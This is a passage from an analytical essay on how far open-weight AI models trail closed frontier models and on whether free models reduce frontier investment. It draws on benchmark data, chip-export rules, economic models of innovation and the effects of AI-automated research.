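A simpler approach is to ask when an open model could first do something at all. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, describes Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. It reports that GLM-5.3 could do this too, five months after the announcement. Doing the same kind of work is easier than doing it equally well, which may explain why this interval is shorter than Barry's.

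### The gap since 2023

Older figures help to show whether the lag is shrinking. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. It scored 113 on Epoch's index, still well short of the 126 scored by GPT-4, which had come out four months earlier. A year later, Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind at release, by Raschka's count.

The gap then seems to have widened sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks open releases on another Artificial Analysis index, puts DeepSeek V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, and Raschka puts that model 130 days behind. The website's figure for V3 may be too high, because it matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, while Epoch scores V3 slightly above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

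Estimates of more recent trends also differ by source. Epoch's average lag rose from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months for early 2026. AISI found the opposite for hacking, with the lag falling from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025 to four to seven months for later ones. Together, the figures don't clearly show the lag disappearing or growing. Lambert wrote in an earlier Interconnects article that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep making more valuable kinds of work possible.

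### Why the real lag is probably longer

Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was two months older than GLM-5.2, so by Zhipu's account the lag in coding was at most two months. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on several tests show how much the choice of test matters.

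| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME) | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 |

A developer can train its model on problems like those in a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model's general ability. Epoch suspects that open developers do this more, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. A test's difficulty also affects the gap it measures. The maths problems are so easy for both models that they can't reveal a gap, while ExploitBench is public and still shows a large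 one. Amazon's tests of very long tasks, on which K3.1 Pro did much worse than the leading Claude models, were both private and hard.

Open models may also be less dependable in everyday use. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text. On a test of professional office work, Claude Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones. But Mozilla attributes that gap to the lack of good software around open models, and only 17% of the developers in its survey complained that the models weren't good enough. A gap caused by weak software isn't evidence about who knows how to train a model.

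However, AISI thinks its setup slightly underrated the open models, because it didn't search for the settings that would suit them best.

The largest unknown is how long companies keep finished models to themselves. Let L be the lag between public releases, h₁ the time the leader waits before releasing a model, and h₂ the time the follower waits. The follower's actual lag is

L + h₁ − h₂.

If the public lag is three months, and the leader holds its model back for four months and the follower for one, the follower is really six months behind. Nobody outside the companies knows the holding times h₁ and h₂ in general, but one case gives an idea of how long they can be. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, then launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Raschka measures the lag of Amazon's Ergo from the launch of Fable 5, which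 puts Ergo 175 days behind at release. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, Ergo was nearly eight months behind what Anthropic already had. Anthropic also credited its October result on 3-SAT to an internal model, so it was still holding back at least one model in the autumn.

### Short of ideas or short of chips

A follower can trail the leader because it has fewer chips or because it doesn't know the leader's method, and only the second kind of delay shows that the leader kept a secret. Suppose a training run needs 120,000 chip-months, where a chip-month is one chip running for a month. A leader with 60,000 chips finishes in two months. A follower with 20,000 chips needs six, so it finishes four months later even if it knows every detail of the method on the day the leader starts. Another follower with 60,000 chips would also finish four months after the leader if it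 took four months to work out the method.

Better methods can make up for fewer chips. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency from K2 to K3. The same improvement would shorten the first follower's run from six months to 2.4.

Epoch's estimates of training compute suggest that know-how spreads quickly, or that several companies can find it for themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took roughly eleven times as many and scored less than two points higher. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took more than eighty times as many and scored slightly lower than K2.5. Epoch labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the estimates don't include compute used in earlier experiments. But even allowing for any help from distillation, a tenfold saving in half a year is hard to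 explain unless Moonshot had very good methods.

Access to chips may still determine how often a follower can release a new model. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that a researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100s to use. Chinese companies had partly compensated by using less of their compute to serve customers, which left more for training, but K3's popularity made that harder.

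Chinese developers got some of their compute from overseas data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips without importing them. A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips entirely.

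This implies that Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, although Lambert's timeline puts K2 and K3 a year apart. If each new model is three months behind at release, a release every six months gives an average lag of 3 + 6/2, or six months. A release every twelve months gives an average lag of nine months, rising to fifteen just before each new release. The lag at release would probably grow too, because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train the final model.

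Moonshot's troubles wouldn't necessarily leave all open models that far behind. Amazon and Meta can buy chips freely, and on 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers slowed and Amazon kept its pace, people who want open weights might wait about six months instead of three.

The rule will also be a rough test of what has been holding Moonshot back. If its models fall further behind while it keeps publishing methods as good as KDA, the main shortage is probably chips. If they hardly fall any further behind, either Moonshot needs less compute than people thought or it has found a way round the rule. The US government was also trying to stop distillation that autumn, so it may be hard to tell which measure caused a slowdown.

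### How excludable frontier knowledge is

A lead of three to seven months is shorter than the one to three years that managers in the Yale survey typically gave for duplicating a major process. Even if unreleased models make the true lag twice the public one, it would be at the low end of that range or below it. AI developers can exclude rivals from a new level of capability for a while, which fits Romer's description of technology as partly excludable.

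A follower can match a leader's test scores by using a different method, so the scores don't show how long the leader's methods stayed secret. If OpenAI had a training trick that nobody else knew, the trick might stay secret for ten years but lose its commercial value in four months because DeepSeek found a different one that worked as well. OpenAI would then have excluded others completely from the trick but hardly at all from the advantage it gave. A leader's methods can also leak immediately while a shortage of chips keeps followers behind. To measure how long secrets last, researchers would need to know when each company first used a particular method, and only the companies have those dates.

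We can't tell from a short lag whether a follower would stall without a leader, because a company that relies on copying and one that does its own research may both be four months behind today.

The value of a lead of a few months also depends on the customer. Someone who wants emails summarised may not notice that a model is four months ahead, while a bank whose software has to withstand attacks may pay a great deal for it. And when progress speeds up, a lead of the same length means a larger gap in capability. The length of a lead is therefore not enough to determine whether closed developers earn enough during it to pay for the next model.

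## Whether free models reduce investment at the frontier

If Dean Ball's cost-recovery argument is right, the release of a good free model should lead investors to put less into the next frontier model than they would have otherwise. Economists have asked similar questions about older industries. The launches of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's K3 in July 2026 also gave investors two occasions to react.

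### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that inventors kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology as profit in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, as NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports. When inventors can't keep the gains, customers get them through lower prices.

That figure comes from two rates. Innovators capture about 7% of an invention's value in the first year, and their profit then falls by about a fifth each year as patents expire, rivals copy the invention and better products appear. If an invention is worth $100 million a year to society, the inventor earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. After fifteen years the inventor has collected about $34 million of the $1.5 billion total, or 2.2%.

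American companies went on innovating for half a century while nearly all the benefits went to other people, which supporters of openness can find reassuring. But Nordhaus counted only the profit above a normal return on investment and risk, so the 2.2% comes on top of what companies needed to make the investment worthwhile. His estimate doesn't show that anyone would spend $5 billion on a model to keep 2% of its value. When the share is this small, a little more copying can also greatly reduce the innovator's extra profit. If the share falls from 2.2% to 1.1%, that profit halves, while everyone else's share rises only from 97.8% to 98.9%.

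Nordhaus also warned investors against overestimating the share of benefits that companies keep. Computer, software and internet companies gained nearly $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this made sense only if the companies would keep about 90% of the benefits of a productivity boom. At the rates he had measured, the gain should have been about $400 billion. If AI investors have made the same mistake, a free model could reduce investment by correcting it, even if it took no income the developers would otherwise have earned.

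### Why competition can work both ways

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared the patents of 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange with profit margins in their industries from 1973 to 1994. They weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, and treated low margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation rose with competition until margins reached around 5%, near the middle of the range of industries, and fell as competition increased further.

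Innovation can also change competition, so they looked at policies that changed competition for other reasons, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. They found a curve of the same shape.

To explain the curve, Aghion and colleagues compared what a firm earns after an innovation with what it earned before. Suppose two companies with equally good technology earn $40 million each. If one gets ahead, it earns $100 million and the other earns nothing. Getting ahead is worth $60 million, and catching up is worth $40 million. Now suppose competition gets tougher, so that evenly matched companies earn $10 million each and a leader earns $90 million. Getting ahead is now worth $80 million, but catching up is worth only $10 million.

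OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, so free models that reduce the profit from their older models may push both to invest more. A company that is well behind has less reason to spend billions on catching up if it will then have to compete with a free product. So free models might leave the leaders spending as much as ever while fewer companies try to catch up.

It is hard to say where frontier AI lies on the curve. Thompson thinks Anthropic sells tokens at a large markup over the cost of computing, which would put the company on the side where more competition helps. But the British study measured profit after all operating costs, which normally include research. By that measure, a developer that spends most of its income on research has a low margin and would appear to face too much competition already.

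Later studies haven't all found the same curve. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, cite supporting evidence from France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, but also American data in which innovation only falls as competition increases and Spanish data in which it only rises. They think the curve has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is more often positive than negative, though they have some stake in this, since Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study. These studies mostly cover rivals that had to charge for their products, so they are weaker evidence about a rival that gives its product away.

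### A developer, its customer and a rival

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an established developer, the incumbent, that chooses what fee to charge and how open to make its AI model. Its customer is a company that adapts the AI model for a product such as a coding assistant. In the second period, a rival developer with a low fee arrives, and the customer can stay or switch.

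Adapting the model to reach quality Q costs the customer, in the first period,

cQ² / (1 + η₁),

where c is a constant and η₁ measures the incumbent's openness, which includes documentation and tools as well as weights. In the second period, the customer compares two costs:

- Staying: cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Switching: cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Q₁ is the quality the customer reached in the first period, which in this model also equals how much people used the product. The customer learned from that use, and k measures how much its experience helps with the incumbent's next model. The incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, lowers the cost of *switching*, because the customer can reuse published tools and configurations with the rival's model. Both developers are fully open in the second period, when they have no later competitor to fear, so η₂ is the same on both lines. If the fees are also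 equal, the customer stays when

kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

In words, the customer stays if its experience with the incumbent is worth at least as much as the help that the incumbent's disclosures give the rival. The incumbent has three reasonable strategies, and the best one depends on k:

- Harvest: charge a high fee, be fully open, and lose the customer later. This is best when experience counts for little.
- Defend: charge a high fee, but disclose little enough to keep the customer.
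- Dominate: charge a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience. The incumbent can then disclose more than under Defend and still keep the customer.

A law that requires full openness can backfire on an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate. One of the paper's numerical examples has a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5, a maximum openness of 1.5 and a k of 0.26.

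| | Incumbent chooses | Law requires full openness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | Dominate | Harvest |
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First-period use | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Second-period use | 13.6 (incumbent's model) | 14.1 (rival's model) |
| Incumbent's profit | 9.5 | 7.8 |

Under the law, even the low fee wouldn't keep the customer. Use would rise to 5.63, making the experience worth 0.26 × 5.63, or 1.46, just below the required openness of 1.5. Since the incumbent will lose the customer anyway, it charges as much as it can now. A small increase in openness therefore raises the fee fivefold. Total welfare, which includes the benefit to users, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

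In this example, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model allows. The same law raises welfare when k is between 0.192 and 0.257, and below 0.192 the incumbent would choose full openness anyway. The trap can also disappear if the customer's experience is useful with the rival's model.

The fee increase depends on the assumption that the incumbent still controls the price of access after becoming fully open. This assumption fits open weights badly. If the incumbent had to publish its weights under a permissive licence, other companies could sell access to the same model for less, and the incumbent would have trouble charging 2.5.

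The result most relevant to Ball's argument is the 18% fall in the incumbent's profit. A developer that expected such a drop might spend less on its next model. But Xu and colleagues hold model quality and research spending fixed, so they can't test whether it would.

### The R1 and K3 shocks

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could build such a model cheaply, American companies would need far fewer chips.

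Companies and investors kept spending after the crash. On 4 February, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors it would make about $75 billion in capital investments that year, and by October it had raised the figure to at least $91 billion. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round that valued it at $300 billion, almost twice its value the previous October. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion nine months after the crash.

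K3's launch on 16 July 2026 had a smaller effect on American shares. The next day the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4%, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 1.2% in afternoon trading, while the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. Zhipu, which releases open-weight models itself, fell the most, by almost 30%. A free model competes most directly with other cheap models, so a new open model may hurt the developers of older open models more than it hurts Anthropic.

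K3's effect is hard to separate from other events at the time. Chip shares had already been falling, and The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* also mentions weak results from Netflix and TSMC, the Iran war and fears about interest rates. The slump continued on 28 July, when South Korea's main share index closed down nearly 11% and an index of American chip companies fell as much as 6% (Roytburg, 2026, *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*).

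Investors also learn from a launch that the leaders face stronger competition, which should lower expected profits, and that AI can be improved more cheaply than they thought, which could raise demand for it. Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* emphasised the second point and called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares misplaced.

### Spending since K3

The four largest American builders of data centres raised their plans for 2026 during the year, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, shows.

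| Company | October plan ($ billion) | January plan ($ billion) | Rise between midpoints ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 170 | 140 or more (estimate) | up to 30 |
| Google | 195–205 | 175–185 | 20 |
| Amazon | 220 | 200 | 20 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 115–135 | 15 |
| All four | 720–740 | 640 or more | up to 85 |

The total hardly changed between July and October, when Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's comparison with 2024 implies that they spent about $250 billion that year, so their 2026 plans are almost three times as large. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total could reach a trillion dollars. Two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together had revenue of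 roughly $100 billion a year by mid-2026, according to the technology site VKTR.

Spending has nearly tripled, but none of this shows what the companies would have spent without open models. Free models have reduced investment by more than $100 billion if the companies' plans would otherwise have reached $850 billion, but have increased it if those plans would have reached only $650 billion.

Supply shortages and contracts could also keep a real effect from showing up in these totals. Suppose the companies wanted to spend $900 billion in 2026, but suppliers could deliver only $730 billion worth of chips and buildings. If K3 then lowered the amount they wanted to spend to $800 billion, they would still spend $730 billion. Something like this shortage exists, since Microsoft blamed its $5 billion cut in October on late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Contracts also slow the response.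 At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, so it couldn't have changed course quickly even if K3 had worried it.

Most of these companies are also a poor test of Ball's argument, which applies better to training runs than to data centres. A better test would compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's training budgets before and after each launch with what they had planned, but outsiders don't have those plans.

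Investment may be more sensitive to the next shock. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, down 70% from a year earlier, and for Amazon, Google and Meta the figure was negative in the last quarter. A company that can't pay for its data centres out of its own income has to borrow or use up savings. In that case, lenders' doubts about whether AI will be profitable matter more than they did in 2025, when these companies still had plenty of cash.

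### Customers who keep paying

Ball's argument also requires free models to take business from closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, examined whether this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for this kind of access.

Closed models processed 80% of the tokens in 2025, although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. They therefore took about 96% of the revenue (80 × 6 = 480, against 20 for open models). Open models scored about 10% lower on the main benchmarks and usually caught up with a given closed model within three to six months.

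Many customers chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that if these customers had switched, the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of its spending. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. People already using open models saved far less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

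Nagle, who also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, describes the $24.8 billion as value that customers failed to collect. Closed developers received it as income and could spend part of it on research. The figure therefore also supports Ball's argument, because it suggests how much revenue closed developers could lose if customers chose only on price and benchmark scores.

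Customers may have good reasons not to switch. They may trust a brand, want to avoid Chinese models, or have built their software around Claude. Some of the open models may also be worse than their scores suggest, since open models tend to do less well on private tests. If so, the true savings are smaller than $24.8 billion, and open models are less of a threat to closed developers.

Customers have become more willing to switch since then. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. In a more recent snapshot of OpenRouter's traffic, open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would now account for about 73% of the revenue instead of 96%. Even with such a large loss of share, their makers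 could earn more if the market grows quickly. The shift has probably gone less far among customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and can change models in minutes.

### Making money from a commodity

Thompson argues that the leading developers could do well even if customers stopped caring whose model they used. Models would then be a commodity like oil or copper, whose sellers charge roughly the same price but have different costs.

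In his example, buyers want 25 units at a price of $20, and three suppliers can each make 10.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

The price can't stay below $20, because C would stop producing and there wouldn't be enough supply for buyers. A therefore earns $10 on every unit, even though its product is no better than anyone else's. C covers its running costs but has nothing left for research or debts, so it eventually goes bankrupt.

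Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably in A's position. They have run models of a given ability for months before anyone else and used that time to make them cheaper to run. He doubts that Chinese models cost less to operate. K3's output costs $15 per million tokens and OpenAI's Sol costs $30, but if K3 needs twice as many tokens to finish a task, the customer pays the same for the output. American prices are high partly because chips are scarce, so the developers could afford to lower their prices when more chips arrive.

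The example leaves out the effect of a free model on A. Suppose a cloud company uses a free model to supply another 10 units at $15 each, and buyers want 28 units at that price. A, B and the cloud company can supply 30, so the price falls to $15 and C closes. A is still the cheapest producer, but its profit before research costs falls to $50. If A had spent $80 on research, its $20 gain becomes a $30 loss. The cloud company did not pay for research, so it will keep selling at any price above its running costs.

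A could make up for this by selling more. If it expanded to 20 units at the same cost, it would earn $100 again. Thompson expects roughly this, because he thinks the use of AI will grow much faster than the cost of training. He also thinks customers stick with the first coding tool they learn, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and that developers can use data from their customers to improve the next model. If he is right about growth, free models can push prices down far without stopping investment, but even the cheapest producer may not earn enough to keep investing if training costs grow as fast as sales.

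### Lambert's case for a slower frontier

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects just after K3's launch, accepted Ball's claim that open models slow investment at the frontier. He described two ways this happens. Closed developers make less profit, so they have less to put into future models. They also find it harder to raise money, because investors expect them to be worth less in the long run. He doubted that either effect would keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

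Unlike Ball, Lambert calls the slowdown "a net good for society". A slower frontier gives people more time to deal with the problems that new abilities create. Cheap models also let more businesses use AI and adapt it to their own work, and leave a few companies with less power. Lambert expects this adoption to start slowly, since each business has to build its own tools, but thinks it could eventually matter more than the closed developers' products. The one danger he sees is that closed models could get so far ahead that adapting an open one is no longer worthwhile.

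The amount of time gained depends on whether free models cut budgets by a fixed percentage or slow their growth. Suppose training budgets would double every year without free models. If free models cut every year's budget by 30%, developers reach each level of spending about six months late, and the delay never gets longer. If free models instead slow growth from 100% a year to 60%, an eightfold increase takes nearly four and a half years instead of three, and the delay keeps growing. Six months might be enough to fix some security holes before a more capable model arrives, but it is a short time to pass a law or retrain workers.

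Lambert also wants American companies to keep making the best models, so that the United States can shape how the technology develops. He expects them to, because American investors have more money and are willing to put it into AI, though he says this is "not a given". His two hopes partly conflict. Catching up costs less than leading, so a fall in investment could slow OpenAI and Anthropic more than Moonshot, at least until Moonshot catches up.

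## What happens to a lead when AI does the research

Lambert's case for a slower frontier assumes that less money means slower progress. How much slower depends on what the money buys, and in 2026 the leading developers were spending a growing share of it on AI systems that do part of their research. If those systems speed up the leader, a four-month lead could become a much larger gap in ability. But the lead could also shrink to less than four months if the systems help followers work out what the leader did.

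### How ideas produce more ideas

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function. Romer used a simple one in 1990, and Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made it more general:

ΔA = θ × R^λ × A^φ.

A is the stock of existing ideas, ΔA is what researchers add to it in a year, and R is the amount of research they do. The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, as Mamba helped the designers of KDA, and negative if new ideas are harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

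Romer set both exponents to 1, so a constant number of researchers would add the same percentage to the stock every year. Jones objected that the United States had about five times as many scientists and engineers doing research in the late 1980s as in 1950, yet its economy was growing no faster. He concluded that φ is below 1. If φ is 0.5 and the stock quadruples, the same team adds half the percentage it did before each year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

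Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) what happens when machines take over the researchers' tasks. For a simple version, let C be the computing power that runs AI researchers, and suppose that the work each chip does rises in proportion to the stock of ideas about AI. Then R = C × A, and the stock grows at the rate

ΔA / A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1).

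Each new idea now improves the researchers too. Even with a fixed number of chips, growth speeds up if λ + φ is above 1, and it slows down if the sum is below 1. When the sum is close to 1, growth changes only gradually. With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.5, growth is only 26% faster after the stock of ideas has increased tenfold. With λ at 0.4 and the same φ, it is 21% slower.

Whether growth speeds up when AI does the research is mostly guesswork. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) use the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when growth speeds up. They estimated it at about 1.2 but thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was plausible.

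Aghion, Jones and Jones also warned that the tasks machines can't do may hold back everything else. Suppose AI does half of the research work 100 times as fast and people do the other half at their old speed. A project then takes 50.5% as long as before, so research goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), a post about its own use of AI, OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

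Experiments could be another bottleneck, since an AI researcher still needs chips to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined spending at four AI laboratories. In one version of their estimates, extra research labour could easily make up for a shortage of computing, but it couldn't in a version that accounted for the need to scale up experiments as frontier models grow.

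### A lead in months and a lead in ideas

Now take two developers. The leader's stock of ideas grows at a steady rate g, so after time t it has grown by a factor of e^(gt). The follower receives every idea after a lag τ, so it has what the leader had τ ago, or e^(g(t − τ)). The leader's advantage is the first divided by the second:

e^(gτ).

A leader four months ahead of a follower has 1.26 times as much knowledge if knowledge doubles every year, and 16 times as much if it doubles every month.

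| Knowledge doubles every | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 1 week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 3 months | 2.52 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 1 month | 16 | 2 | 1.17 |

The figure 1.26 appears twice because only the product gτ matters. If AI makes research four times as fast and also cuts the lag to a quarter, the follower is no worse off than before. Yudkowsky and Hanson can be read as disagreeing about whether research speeds up faster than the lag shrinks.

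AI can shorten only the part of a follower's lag that is spent on work. Suppose a follower waits two months for the leader to release its model and then needs two months to match it. If AI does that work twelve times as fast, the lag falls from four months to about 2.2. If knowledge doubles every month, the leader then knows 4.5 times as much as the follower, instead of 16 times. But the faster research goes, the more the leader gains from each month of secrecy. If it keeps its model to itself for six months instead of two, it will know 72 times as much as the follower.

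A follower without the newest AI also works more slowly. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast, getting as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. In the example above, a disadvantage of that size would add only four days to the copying. It would hurt a follower's own research more, because the follower would fall further behind every month.

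The model assumes knowledge grows at a constant rate, and a burst of progress would have a different effect. Suppose knowledge doubles every month for three months and then goes back to doubling every year. With a four-month lag, the leader has about 8.5 times as much knowledge as the follower when the burst ends. Four months later, the leader is back to having 1.26 times as much. A burst therefore gives a lasting advantage only if the leader uses those months to get something the follower can't copy, such as chips or customers.

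A pause could shorten a lead. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, as Willison describes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers stop at agreed limits until they can monitor their models better. If a developer with a four-month lead waited four months at such a limit, a follower could catch up. However, the leader might keep making progress during the wait. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that developers would use the time to find better ways to train.

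### When every idea is public

If developers published everything at once, τ would be zero and no developer would know more than another. The developer with the most computing power would still find more of the next ideas, because the formula also includes C.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 was trained with eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Suppose two developers' research computing differs by the same factor and λ is 0.6. The larger one finds ideas 11^0.6, or about 4.2, times as fast, so it is first to about four out of five of them. But because λ is below 1, each addition to a developer's computing power speeds up its research by less than the one before. If ten small developers search in different directions, together they find ideas ten times as fast as one of them, so they would be first to 70% of the ideas and the large developer to 30%. Hanson's community of innovators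 can therefore find more ideas than one large developer, provided that its members search in different directions.

The small developers would still get less use out of what they found. Any of the eleven could read about a new method the day it was published, but the large one could use it to train a model on eleven times as many chips.

Automation makes this shortage more important. A follower with few chips could once make up for some of the difference by hiring excellent people. As AI takes over their work, research also needs chips, and a chip running an AI researcher can't train a model or serve customers at the same time. Developers readily move computing from one job to another. When OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model in August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increased work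 on other models offset 85% of the reduction.

A few companies control most of this equipment. The best public count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025), is getting old. It found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15%. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, leaving governments and universities with little. Spending since then suggests that companies still dominate, as four American companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres. They rent some of that capacity to others, so the companies that own the chips don't always decide what research is done with them.

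Many universities already can't afford to use AI agents as researchers. By October the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000. A university group of twenty would have to pay $12 million a year to match that use, nearly as much as renting the computing for the whole Apertus model would cost.

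### What AI researchers could do in 2026

OpenAI's second post called *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, estimates how often agents finished, without human help, the tasks its researchers gave them. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

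Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at. Still, when tasks depend on one another, raising the success rate on each task raises the chance of finishing the whole project by a larger factor. If a project needs five consecutive tasks and each succeeds independently 23% of the time, agents finish it unaided about once in 1,600 attempts. At 46%, they finish it about once in 49. At 90%, they would finish it more than half the time.

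In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this three days of research "output", but OpenAI counted hours of activity, and an agent can spend eight hours on something useless. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

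Agents are weakest at having new ideas, judging by a test from Epoch AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one human researchers had just published, which the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, and many human researchers would also have failed to find it. But another Epoch study supports the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first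 attempts.

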